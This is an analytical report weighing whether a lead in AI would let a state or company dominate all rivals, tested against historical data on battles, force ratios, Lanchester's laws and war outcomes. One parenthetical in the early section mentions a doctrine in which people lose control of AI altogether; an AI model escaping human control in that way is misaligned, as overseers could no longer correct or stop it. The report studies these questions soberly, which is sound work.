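# Would a lead in AI give a decisive strategic advantage? The evidence from battles and wars

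## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it is now common in arguments about AI policy, especially those about the United States and China. Some writers hold that if one country or company built AI far more capable than people before anyone else did, it could use that AI to gain weapons, wealth and plans that nobody else could match. They think a lead of a few months might be enough.

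Much of that claim is about what a state with better weapons or more resources can do to weaker states, whether or not its advantage comes from AI. Historians and political scientists have spent decades compiling lists of battles, wars and threats, with the strength of each side and the outcome. These lists can show how large a military lead had to be in the past before its holder could count on winning, and how much the winner then gained, though they cannot settle what a superhuman AI would be able to do.

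### What the definition demands

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Winning a battle or a war achieves much less. A battle settles who holds a piece of ground, and a war settles a dispute, usually with one opponent or coalition. The loser of a war usually survives, with its own government and the remains of its army. In 1991 an American-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and drove it out of Kuwait. Few modern wars have been more lopsided, yet the coalition did not gain control even of Iraq, which Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years.

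*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes lasting supremacy more specifically. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, separates whether a project gets a decisive strategic advantage from whether it uses that advantage to form a singleton. This distinction matters less than it seems for a test against history, because an advantage that runs out before its holder can act on it was never sufficient for domination.

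The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, qualifies the idea in two ways. First, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Second, domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because it may require safety from every existing or future attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons and could do terrible damage with them, but none dominates the world.

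### The claim and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that if AI progress explodes, a lead of only months could be decisive, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that perhaps no single step in capability is enough for dominance, and that a leader at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it.

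Aschenbrenner has company. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected statements by experts and found enough agreement among some of them to speak of a "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. They expect the leader's AI to design and run new weapons, and the leader then to neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply. Adherents of the opposing "replacement doctrine" think AI will do a large share of human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. (The third doctrine is that people lose control of the AI altogether. The record of wars has little to offer on that, and the question of what a lead would give its holder only arises if the holder stays in control.)

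In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence and say that the dominance doctrine depends on two conditions. The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, because otherwise other states could run their own projects and keep up. It must also undermine existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones. "Advantage is necessarily relative", they write, so a leader that improves enormously gains nothing on a rival that improves as fast.

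### Five links

Between being ahead in AI and dominating the world there are at least five steps:

1. A lead in AI becomes a lead in fielded military power: working weapons, in useful numbers, in trained hands.
2. That military lead wins battles.
3. The battles win the war.
4. The war achieves the political aim for which the leader fought it.
5. The result holds against all rivals, and it lasts.

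Judging whether an AI lead would turn into fielded power requires both measurements of AI and military history, particularly how long armies have taken to get from a new design to enough weapons to matter. This conversion can't be taken for granted. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff expect superhuman AI soon and fear it. Yet their 2025 paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists turning an AI advantage into a decisive advantage as a challenge separate from keeping the lead. It also lists how to measure an American lead among the questions that still need research.

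Datasets of individual battles record each side's troops and equipment, the casualties and the winner. They allow comparisons by force ratio, the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. For wars, the main source is the Correlates of War project, which lists the wars between states since 1816 and gives yearly figures for each state's population, industry and armed forces. The project combines these figures into an index of national material power called CINC. Political scientists use it to calculate a capability ratio, which is one side's share of the two sides' combined score. Lindley and Schildkraut used the project's data to work out how often states that started wars won them. They reasoned that if states start wars intending to win, how often they lose is a rough measure of how often their leaders miscalculate.

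A list of winners is less useful for judging whether a state achieved its political aims. A state can defeat the enemy's army, be listed as the victor, and still not get what it went to war for. So the evidence here has to include detailed accounts of particular wars, especially those the stronger side lost, and the record of compellent threats, in which one state threatens force unless another changes what it is doing.

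The data are thinnest on whether a result holds against everybody and lasts. They consist of a few conquests across very large technological gaps, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the record of how technologies diffuse. By the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the atomic monopoly ran from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, a little over four years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion against $9.3 billion, and finds that neither advantage had produced a durable gap in capability. This is a real problem for anyone who expects leads to last by default, but a weaker objection to the dominance doctrine, whose adherents expect the pattern to change once AI does most of the research.

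The number of rivals also matters, particularly when the leader is a company. In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Ten thousand times that budget is $10 trillion, and the world then produced around $80 trillion a year. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A large state would need a much smaller multiple because it would start with far more resources.

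Some conceivable routes to a decisive advantage skip the middle of the chain. Rivals might give in to a threat without a battle, or the leader might disable their armed forces by hacking, which Aschenbrenner suggests as one way a short lead could suffice. Such routes still require the leader to turn its AI lead into a usable weapon, and the result to last.

### Reading the numbers

Judging the evidence takes only a few statistical ideas, which one invented example can explain. The example is a dataset of 100 wars, each with a winner and a loser, in which the side with more resources won 70. That side's win rate, the share of cases it won, is 70 per cent.

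Whether 70 per cent is impressive depends on the base rate, which here is how often a guess that ignores resources would pick the winner. A coin toss would be right half the time, but there is usually other information to go on. Maoz (1983), in *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976*, set out to explain the recurring finding that states which start disputes win them disproportionately often. Suppose, then, that the side that started the war won 60 of the 100. Always betting on the initiator would produce 40 mistakes, and always betting on the side with more resources would produce 30, which is a quarter fewer. A coin toss would produce about 50 mistakes, so measured against that, the improvement over guessing is 40 per cent.

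In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force. It did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did about ten times as well. At least part of the failure therefore lay in the standard ratio, so its poor performance doesn't show that material power hardly matters.

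A base rate also has to come from comparable cases. *Revenge of the Experts*, an article from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, gives the example of forecasting war from how often any two countries fight in a given year. That rate is close to zero because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about, so it is nearly useless to an analyst watching two that do. The problem is similar for AI. Wars between roughly equal armies are a poor guide to a contest between armies a generation apart, and requiring a closer match leaves fewer cases to learn from.

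An advantage can greatly raise a side's average chance of winning without guaranteeing that it wins. In the invented list, having more resources raises that chance from 50 to 70 per cent, which is a large effect, but the stronger side still loses 30 wars. A state that had to beat four rivals one after another, with a 70 per cent chance each time, would beat all four only 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real contests would not be independent, as this calculation assumes, because the winner might grow with each conquest or the remaining rivals might combine against it. But complete domination requires near certainty in each contest, far more than a good average chance of winning.

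Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argue that studies of conflict have produced many statistically significant results, meaning patterns that chance alone would rarely create, but little accurate guidance about where conflict will break out. With enough cases, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Power transition theory explains competition between states by their relative national power. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study of great-power rivalry, argues that the theory's broad measures are poor predictors of how a specific conflict will end. Every list of wars is also distorted, because it omits disputes in which one side backed down and no war followed.

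### How large is a modest lead?

Evidence can't count against the claim that "a modest lead would be decisive" unless the claim includes a number for the size of the lead. Without one, any defeat of the leader can be explained by saying the lead was too small.

Besides his claim about a lead of months, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one, two or three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. He forecasts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, the slow end of that forecast, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of military technology. A lead of three months would equal two and a half years, which is less than the difference in age between much of the equipment inside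 a single army. So even if his forecast is right, the Gulf War comparison does not support the claim about months. For that claim to hold, progress would have to be much faster, or a weapon such as superhuman hacking would have to work before anyone had built a new army.

A lead can be stated as a length of time or as a ratio of capability, but converting one into the other requires knowing the speed of progress. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, a project three months ahead is about 19 per cent better than its rival, but if capability doubles every month, it is eight times better. This is why the two sides of the argument can reach different conclusions from the same gap in time. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Since leads of that length are ordinary, anyone who thinks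 the next one will be decisive has to explain what would make it different.

This report starts in the middle of the chain, where the data are best, with how numbers and weapon quality affect the odds in a battle and how often the side with more resources wins the war. It then explains why good odds fall short of certainty, including how skilfully armies use their weapons and how stronger sides have lost. Next it examines conquests across very large gaps and the years of American nuclear monopoly, which are the closest history comes to a test of domination. After these, it considers how much military power an AI lead could produce, so that it can compare three sizes of lead, with a number for each, against the historical record.

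## Battles: how numbers and weapon quality change the odds

Armies that outnumber their opponents win more often, though less reliably than most people would guess. The best data come from the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that compiles records of battles, partly under contract to the US Defense Department. Its post *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* is part of a series on 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991 for which the institute has both the force ratio and the outcome. Of these engagements, 576 took place in the Second World War, and a typical force had 10,000 to 20,000 people.

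### Numbers

| Attackers per defender | Attacker's win rate, all engagements (cases) | Attacker's win rate without limited attacks (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% (2) | 0% (2) |
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% (9) | 25% (8) |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% (77) | 52% (62) |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% (150) | 62% (133) |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% (123) | 66% (108) |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% (56) | 80% (49) |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% (53) | 83% (48) |
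| 3.00–3.49 | 69% (48) | 70% (40) |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% (30) | 76% (29) |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% (66) | 73% (55) |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% (17) | 88% (17) |
| 8.20 and above | 100% (22) | 100% (19) |

(The institute's rows for all engagements add up to 653 cases, 19 short of its stated total.)

An attacker with somewhat fewer troops than the defender won 42 per cent of the time, and one with two and a half to three times as many won 83 per cent of the time. So numbers can roughly double the chance of winning, but they are much less useful for predicting the outcome of a particular battle. Always predicting that the attacker would win would have been right in about 63 per cent of these engagements. Predicting an attacker win only when the attacker had at least as many troops, and a defender win otherwise, would have raised that to about 66 per cent. The gain is small because attackers won more than half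 the time at every force ratio above one and seldom attacked when outnumbered.

The win rate also rises unevenly with the force ratio. It falls from 83 per cent just below three to one to 65 per cent between four and six to one. Part of this drop arises because the institute counted a whole division as attacking even when it sent only one battalion to probe the enemy's position. If the probe failed, the database shows an unsuccessful attack at a large force ratio. When the institute removed 102 engagements with limited action of this kind, the win rate between four and six to one rose to 73 per cent. With about 50 cases in each group, chance could easily produce the remaining gap of ten points.

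Commanders' choices probably flatten the curve too. Generals tend to gather four times the defender's numbers when the defender's position is strong enough to require them. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit 2000) lists three American attacks at Kochi Ridge on Okinawa in 1945 that failed although the attackers had between 2.9 and 3.9 times as many troops as the Japanese. Attackers with fewer troops usually have some other advantage, or they would not attack. This selection effect means the table understates how much extra soldiers would help an army if everything else stayed the same.

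The institute's win rates also count draws as failures to win. In its three First World War cases near three to one, the attacker won once. The other two, at Bazentin Ridge on the Somme and in the first landing at the Dardanelles, were draws in which the attacker gained ground.

At ratios above eight to one, attackers won all 22 engagements, the closest result in the table to the near certainty that world domination would require. But 22 wins don't establish near certainty, because a side with an 87 per cent chance of winning each engagement would win 22 in a row about once in twenty tries.

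American officers learn a simpler version of this, the three-to-one rule, under which an attacker needs three times the defender's troops to take a prepared position. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian 2019) traces such ratios to the nineteenth century, including German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In the 1980s the rule became part of a dispute about whether NATO could hold off the Warsaw Pact. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it, and the military analyst Joshua Epstein attacked it using the research of Trevor Dupuy, after whom the institute is named. According to a 2014 US Army manual, defenders have historically had a better than 50 per cent chance of defeating a force about three times as strong.

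The Dupuy Institute's data contradict the manual. When attackers outnumbered defenders by between 3.0 and 3.5 to one, defenders won or drew only 31 per cent of engagements. The three-to-one rule may still hold in a more modest form, as a rule about superiority at the point of attack, which is how Christian describes it. The database counts everyone in the engagement, so an attacker with an overall advantage of 1.5 to one could well have had three to one where it broke through.

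In the institute's 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, numbers hardly seem to matter. Attackers with half to nearly all of the defender's strength won 54 per cent of the time, and attackers with 2.0 to 2.4 times its strength won 50 per cent. The institute attributes this to how it selected the battles, to the lack of regular trained armies, and to attackers whose advantages in morale, training or position outweighed their lack of numbers. Better-trained defenders could also overcome a larger army. Attackers with 2.5 to 3.5 times the defender's strength lost three of twelve battles, and the institute argues that the defender had the better army in each. One of these defenders was Zachary Taylor's American force, which beat Santa Anna's Mexican army at Buena Vista in 1847.

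If differences in quality hide the effect of numbers, the effect should be easier to see when the two sides were similar in quality. The American Civil War is a good test because both armies drew their officers mainly from West Point and used most of the same weapons and tactics. In the institute's 49 Civil War battles, attackers with fewer troops than the defender won 2 of 14, those with one to two times as many won 8 of 26, and those with more than twice as many won 6 of 9. The sample is small, but the pattern is much clearer than in the full set of 243 battles.

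### Quality

The institute's records of 1943 and 1944 allow a more direct comparison. They include 116 engagements on the western front in 1944 between German and British or American armies that the institute judged roughly equal in competence. All five attacks at about even numbers failed. When the ratio of attackers to defenders was between 1.15 and 1.88, 21 per cent of attacks failed, and between 1.95 and 2.56, 10 per cent failed. At 2.71 or more, the attacker advanced in all 42 cases.

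The Dupuy Institute studied the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk on the eastern front in 1943, partly because both armies attacked there at different times and many of the same units took part throughout. This lets us compare German and Soviet attacks at similar force ratios in the same region and year.

| Attackers per defender | German attacks that succeeded (cases) | Soviet attacks that succeeded (cases) |
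|---|---|---|
| About even or fewer | 80% (5) | 30% (10) |
| About 1.2 to 1.9 | 94% (17) | 50% (11) |
| 1.9 and above | 100% (21) | 56% (9) |

Soviet attackers who outnumbered the defender by two or three to one did no better, and probably worse, than German attackers with equal numbers. The institute concluded that German divisions were two or three times better than Soviet ones. Much of that gap probably came from training and experience, the kind of skill that the political scientist Stephen Biddle puts at the centre of modern warfare, so it shouldn't be attributed to better tanks. The advantage did not save the German army, which had 280,000 troops against about 980,000 attackers in the Soviet counteroffensive at Kursk, by Yigit's figures.

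A better force can also defeat a larger one. Yigit found that in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, attackers who outnumbered the defenders won only two of eleven battles. Yigit attributed this to Israel's control of the air and its army's discipline and strategy.

Yigit's own data, from a US Army dataset of 660 battles between 1600 and 1982, confirm that numbers help on average. The curves fitted to the two world wars imply that raising the force ratio from one to three would lift the attacker's chance of winning from about 59 to 74 per cent in the First World War and from about 62 to 72 per cent in the Second. Neither pattern was statistically significant in Yigit's test, so any single row of tables like these is weak evidence.

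### From battles to campaigns

A small edge in battles might grow into a large one in a campaign. An army whose divisions win slightly more of their fights could break through somewhere, surround the enemy and destroy it. If this happened regularly, a modest military lead would affect campaigns far more than it affects any one battle.

The Dupuy Institute tested this idea in posts that accompany *Another AI issue (#3)*, using operations by whole armies with forces of 60,000 people or more. It had data on 196 operations and sorted 94 of them by outcome. Where the attack failed, the attacker had on average 1.80 times the defender's numbers. The average ratio was higher in successful attacks, but it was nearly the same whether the attacker broke through (2.75) or gained ground without breaking through (2.69).

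The attacker's losses relative to the defender's varied with the outcome of the attack. For each soldier the defender lost, the attacker lost 1.66 in failed attacks, 1.51 in slow advances and 0.64 in breakthroughs. In the eight cases where the attacker surrounded the defender, often just after a breakthrough, it lost one soldier for every twenty the defender lost. Some armies broke through with fewer troops than the enemy, as Germany did at Gazala in 1942 and Israel did in Sinai and on the Golan Heights in 1967.

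The institute had found the same patterns in division-level fighting. It concluded that a minor advantage does not seem to grow at the higher level, and thought the slow movement of the front in Ukraine since late 2022 supported this.

This test is rough because it compares averages across different campaigns and doesn't follow one army's edge from its battles up to its campaign. But the institute's longer list of wins and losses, which omits limited attacks, shows no sign of compounding either. Attackers with no numerical advantage won 14 of 21 campaigns. Those with up to twice the defender's numbers won 42 of 58, and those with between two and four times as many won 26 of 40. Attackers won every time only when they had more than four times the defender's numbers, in 15 campaigns. A leader whose forces were slightly better than a rival's would therefore have little reason to expect the campaign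 to multiply that edge.

### Lanchester's laws

Analysts often compare better weapons with more weapons using equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in a book on aircraft in warfare. According to Christian, Lanchester thought that in ancient battles about the same number of men on each side could strike at the enemy at any one moment, so a larger army could not use all its strength at once. Modern firearms changed this by letting many soldiers shoot at the same few targets.

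Suppose that A and B are the numbers still fighting on each side. Let *a* be the rate at which one fighter on side A destroys enemies, and *b* the same rate for a fighter on side B. If everyone can see and aim at a target, each side's losses per unit of time depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −*b*B  and  dB/dt = −*a*A

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dA/dB = *b*B / *a*A,  so  *a*A dA = *b*B dB

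Integrating from the starting numbers A₀ and B₀ gives:

*a*(A₀² − A²) = *b*(B₀² − B²)

If the two sides fight until one has nobody left, side A wins when *a*A₀² is greater than *b*B₀². Under this square law, a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

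Unaimed fire works differently. Artillery that shells a wood without seeing who is in it will hit more people if there are more people in the wood. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −*b*AB  and  dB/dt = −*a*AB

Dividing again gives dA/dB = *b*/*a*, and integrating gives:

*a*(A₀ − A) = *b*(B₀ − B)

Side A now wins when *a*A₀ is greater than *b*B₀. Under this rule, called the linear law, doubling a force's numbers helps exactly as much as doubling its quality.

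Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of equal quality. The larger side destroys the smaller under both laws, but it loses 500 soldiers under the linear law and only 134 under the square law. If it then fights a second force of 500 under the square law, it wins again and has 707 soldiers left, having destroyed as many soldiers as it started with. This is the mathematical case for concentrating one's own forces and attacking the enemy's while they are divided.

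### Three Mustangs for each jet

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, applies this reasoning to AI. One of the four competitions is between quantity and quality, and its main historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report gives the Me 262 a lethality advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, since 9 × 1² = 1 × 3².

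ScienceBlog also describes a future battle in which 300 autonomous fighters with the same ninefold edge face 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The result depends on what "ninefold" means. ScienceBlog describes each advanced fighter as able to kill nine enemies for every one lost. Under the square law, that ratio holds only when the two sides have equal numbers. With 300 fighters against 950 drones, the fighters would start by destroying fewer than three drones for each loss, and the ratio would get worse as the fight went on. If they destroyed nine for each loss whatever the numbers, the linear law would apply, and they would shoot down all 950 drones and lose about 106 fighters.

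The actual Me 262 is a poor test of either law because Germany could never use it at full strength. It arrived late, its engines were unreliable because materials were scarce, and Allied attacks on fuel supplies kept many of the jets on the ground. German pilots claimed to have shot down 542 Allied aircraft with it, but it had little effect on the war. According to Zimmer's account of the raid on Berlin on 18 March 1945, Me 262s faced more than 1,220 bombers and their Mustang escorts.

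ScienceBlog reports that RAND's analysts think nine to one is probably about the largest edge any side can get over a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft is weak evidence for such a general limit. ASPI Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses another RAND analysis, of an air war with China, in which the side with better aircraft had an edge of 27 to one and still lost to superior numbers. Under the square law, a little over five times as many aircraft would be enough to cancel that edge. Someone who expects AI to produce a decisive advantage could also reply that a rival who had fallen far enough behind would no longer count as sophisticated.

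The argument about cost is stronger. The report estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern fighter with a pilot, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Robotic aircraft need no life support or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years. For the price of one J-20, a country could buy almost five robotic fighters, which would make up for a 22-fold disadvantage in quality under the square law but only a 4.7-fold one under the linear law. If AI makes large numbers of weapons this cheap, winning will depend more on factories, and a country that leads in AI does not necessarily lead in manufacturing.

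Two of the other competitions also affect how much an AI leader could gain. In the contest between hiding and finding, RAND's analysts expect AI to help the side that hides, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. They point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weak because a commander needs only a good guess, not a perfect solution. They also make a simpler and stronger argument, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

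They think AI could eventually favour defenders against cyber attack by writing software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems would themselves become targets. That would make hacking a less likely route to a decisive advantage, but only once the defender has replaced its old software, and a leader that was months ahead might attack before then.

(The fourth competition is between centralised and decentralised command. RAND's analysts expect armies to keep a mixture of the two, because front-line units and headquarters will still know different things.)

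### How well the laws fit

Testing Lanchester's laws requires daily records of both sides' strength and losses, which exist for only a few campaigns. Yigit summarises five tests:

- Bracken combined tanks, artillery, armoured carriers and troops into one measure of strength for the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign in 1944. The linear law fitted best.
- Fricker used data from the whole Ardennes campaign, added air sorties, and found that none of the basic laws fitted.
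- Clemens found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Battle of Kursk. A "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's, did better.
- Turker, also working on Kursk, found that many different models fitted about equally well and that none of the basic ones fitted very well.
- Hartley and Helmbold found that a square law with constant rates did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Splitting the campaign into three battles improved the fit, but a model in which casualties were simply constant did just as well.

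Horwood, MacKay and Price, in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, tested the square law on several air campaigns and found that air combat did not obey it, even though the law should work best where pilots can see and aim at individual targets. Attack and defence followed different patterns, and the researchers argue that theorists who stress concentration and the offensive have overlooked this difference.

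Other rules relating numbers to losses have done no better. A RAND combat model used the rule that an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one loses three times as many troops, so that both sides lose the same fraction of their forces. The Dupuy Institute looked for battles that fit this rule and found one among 243 from before 1900 and one among 628 from the twentieth century.

The fit is poor partly because armies rarely fight until nobody is left. They retreat, receive reinforcements and keep part of their strength out of the battle. The rates *a* and *b* also change, because the enemy adapts to new weapons. Yigit found that armies spread out as weapons became more lethal, and that daily casualty rates fell over four centuries as a result. A gun that can kill ten times as many people in a test has a smaller advantage in battle once its targets have moved apart and taken cover.

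The square law fits air combat badly, so the Me 262's ninefold edge in quality would have been harder to offset with numbers than RAND concluded. RAND's conclusion that three times as many Mustangs would have been enough depends on the square law, which is the version of the equations most favourable to numbers. If strength grew with numbers to the power of 1.5, halfway between the square and linear laws, it would take 4.3 times as many Mustangs, and under the linear law it would take nine times as many.

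The same uncertainty applies to how much better weapons would have to be to make victory nearly certain. In the division-level data, attackers won every time only when they outnumbered the defender by more than eight to one. Matching that advantage through quality alone would take weapons eight times as good under the linear law and 64 times as good under the square law. This conversion is rough because those attackers mostly had weapons of the same generation as the defenders'. But it suggests that, between forces of equal size, a ninefold edge in quality could be equivalent to anything from a nine to one advantage in numbers, which would make victory nearly certain, down to about three to one, at which attackers won roughly 70 per cent of the time.

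## Wars: how often the side with more resources wins

Resources should matter more in a war than in a battle, because a war can last long enough for a country to train new soldiers and build new weapons. In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers, and the United States had three in the Pacific. American shipyards then built about a hundred carriers of all sizes before the war ended, while Japan could build far fewer.

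Yet political scientists who have compared countries' resources with the outcomes of their wars and disputes have often found only a weak connection. There is good evidence for two possible explanations, that resources decide fewer wars than most people suppose and that researchers have measured resources badly.

### The standard index

Most of this research uses data from the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict between states as a war if it killed at least 1,000 combatants within a year. The project lists 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007. Its *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives six figures for every state in every year from 1816 to 2022: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

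CINC, the project's index of national power, is the average of a state's six world shares. For state *i*, with *x* standing for the amount of each component *k*:

CINCᵢ = (1/6) × Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ / world total of *x*ₖ)

A state with a tenth of the world's soldiers, a tenth of its steel and so on would score 0.10. The capability ratio follows from these scores:

capability ratio of A = CINC_A / (CINC_A + CINC_B)

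Two equal states each have a ratio of 0.50. A two-to-one advantage gives the stronger state 0.67, and a ten-to-one advantage gives it 0.91.

The Correlates of War Project warns that the quality of the figures behind the index varies greatly from state to state and year to year. In one early version, a typing error gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about one million. Fixing that single entry lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

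A bigger problem is what the index counts. Three of its six components are counts of people, so a large, poor country can score as well as a small, industrial one that would easily defeat it. The First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 is a good example. Qing China had about 400 million people and Britain about 27 million, so China had 94 per cent of the two countries' combined population. Suppose, for simplicity, that it also had 94 per cent of their combined soldiers and city-dwellers. Britain could then have had all of the iron and steel, all of the energy and all of the military spending, and in a world of only these two countries it would still have scored just 0.53:

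(3 × 0.06 + 3 × 1.00) / 6 = 0.53

A capability ratio of 0.53 suggests a nearly even contest, but a British expedition of around 20,000 soldiers and sailors won the war, and China had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade. This mismatch does not appear in the project's war data, because the project does not count China as a member of the international system until 1860 and so leaves the First Opium War off its list of wars between states. The list omits most colonial conquests for the same kind of reason, so many of the most one-sided contests of the nineteenth century are missing.

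The formula also lets a third country change the capability ratio between two others. Suppose an index has only two components, people and steel. State A has 90 people and 10 tonnes of steel, and state B has 10 people and 90 tonnes. If they are the only states in the world, each scores 0.50. If a third state then appears with hardly any people and 900 tonnes of steel, A's score falls to 0.455 and B's falls to 0.095, because B's steel is now a small part of the world total. A's score is now nearly five times B's, although neither country has changed.

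### Barely better than guessing

Stephen Biddle wrote that the standard measures of military capability are "actually no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". Beckley (2010) quotes him in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* and says that several scholars have found that the materially weaker side won about half of all modern wars. Beckley also cites Steven Rosen's 1972 study *War Power and the Willingness to Suffer*, whose title refers to the usual explanation, that a weaker side can win by accepting losses that the stronger side will not.

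"About half" probably understates how often the stronger side wins. In Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of very unequal conflicts since 1800, which Beckley also cites, the stronger side won about 70 per cent of the time, even though the study includes many wars against insurgents.

A list of 95 wars is also too short to measure a win rate precisely. If the stronger side's true chance of winning were 60 per cent, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent by chance. The uncertainty is greater for lopsided wars because there are fewer of them. With 20 wars at a ratio of ten to one and a true win rate of 85 per cent, the observed rate could plausibly range from about 70 to 100 per cent.

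The test by Carroll and Kenkel largely avoids this problem because it uses militarized disputes, which are far more numerous than wars. Most disputes end in stalemate, so a forecaster can do fairly well without knowing anything about the two countries. Suppose that 70 of every 100 disputes end in stalemate and each side wins 15. A forecaster could give those same percentages for every dispute. The capability ratio is useful only if it improves on those forecasts, for example by giving the stronger state a 25 per cent chance of winning and the weaker state 5 per cent. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio hardly improves the forecasts.

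Carroll and Kenkel's alternative, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, uses machine learning to estimate the probability that one state would win if it came into conflict with another. An ensemble of models, which combines the forecasts of several methods, takes each of the six components as a separate predictor and learns from past disputes how they relate to the outcome. The components therefore need not matter equally or simply add up. For instance, the ensemble can learn that a large population helps a state much more if the state also has heavy industry.

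The DOE score's tenfold gain over the capability ratio may still be modest, so it does not show that resources settle most disputes. As a hypothetical example, if the capability ratio removed 2 per cent of a forecaster's error, a score ten times as good would remove only 20 per cent.

Carroll and Kenkel also put their score into 18 existing studies that had used the capability ratio to control for power. The score usually improved the fit, including on cases held back from the analysis. Testing on held-back cases is useful because a flexible model can fit the data it was built on and still predict new cases poorly.

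*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, finds less benefit in new measures of power. It compares many measures, finds that all are strongly correlated, and concludes that choosing one over another is unlikely to change a study's results much. Both findings can be true. Any sensible measure will put the United States far above Tonga, and the measures will agree on most other pairs of countries too, but most of those pairs never come into conflict. Countries that do fight are often closer in strength, so the choice of measure can change which side looks stronger.

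The DOE score is hard to use for estimating how much a two-to-one advantage helps, because it gives a probability for each pair of countries that isn't based on a simple ratio. The model was also trained on disputes in which the sides had ordinary mixtures of soldiers, steel and energy. If AI let a country with a small army do things that no army has done before, the training data would contain no similar cases.

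### Wealth per head

Another response to CINC's weakness is to look for a better measure of quality. Beckley argues that earlier tests of material power were unfair because they checked whether states with more troops or larger economies lost fewer soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed. That ratio measures an army's quality rather than its size. States with huge populations often make up for poor equipment with numbers, so they can lose more soldiers than the enemy and still win. In both world wars, for example, Russia sent many soldiers into battle without rifles.

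It is therefore fairer to compare an army's quality with its country's wealth per person. Rich countries tend to make more reliable equipment and can afford to train with it. They also have more technicians and managers to keep an army supplied. High defence spending alone is a poor substitute for these advantages. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but in 1938 it had only 2.8 per cent of the world's manufacturing. It entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft and 3.5-ton tanks armed with machine guns.

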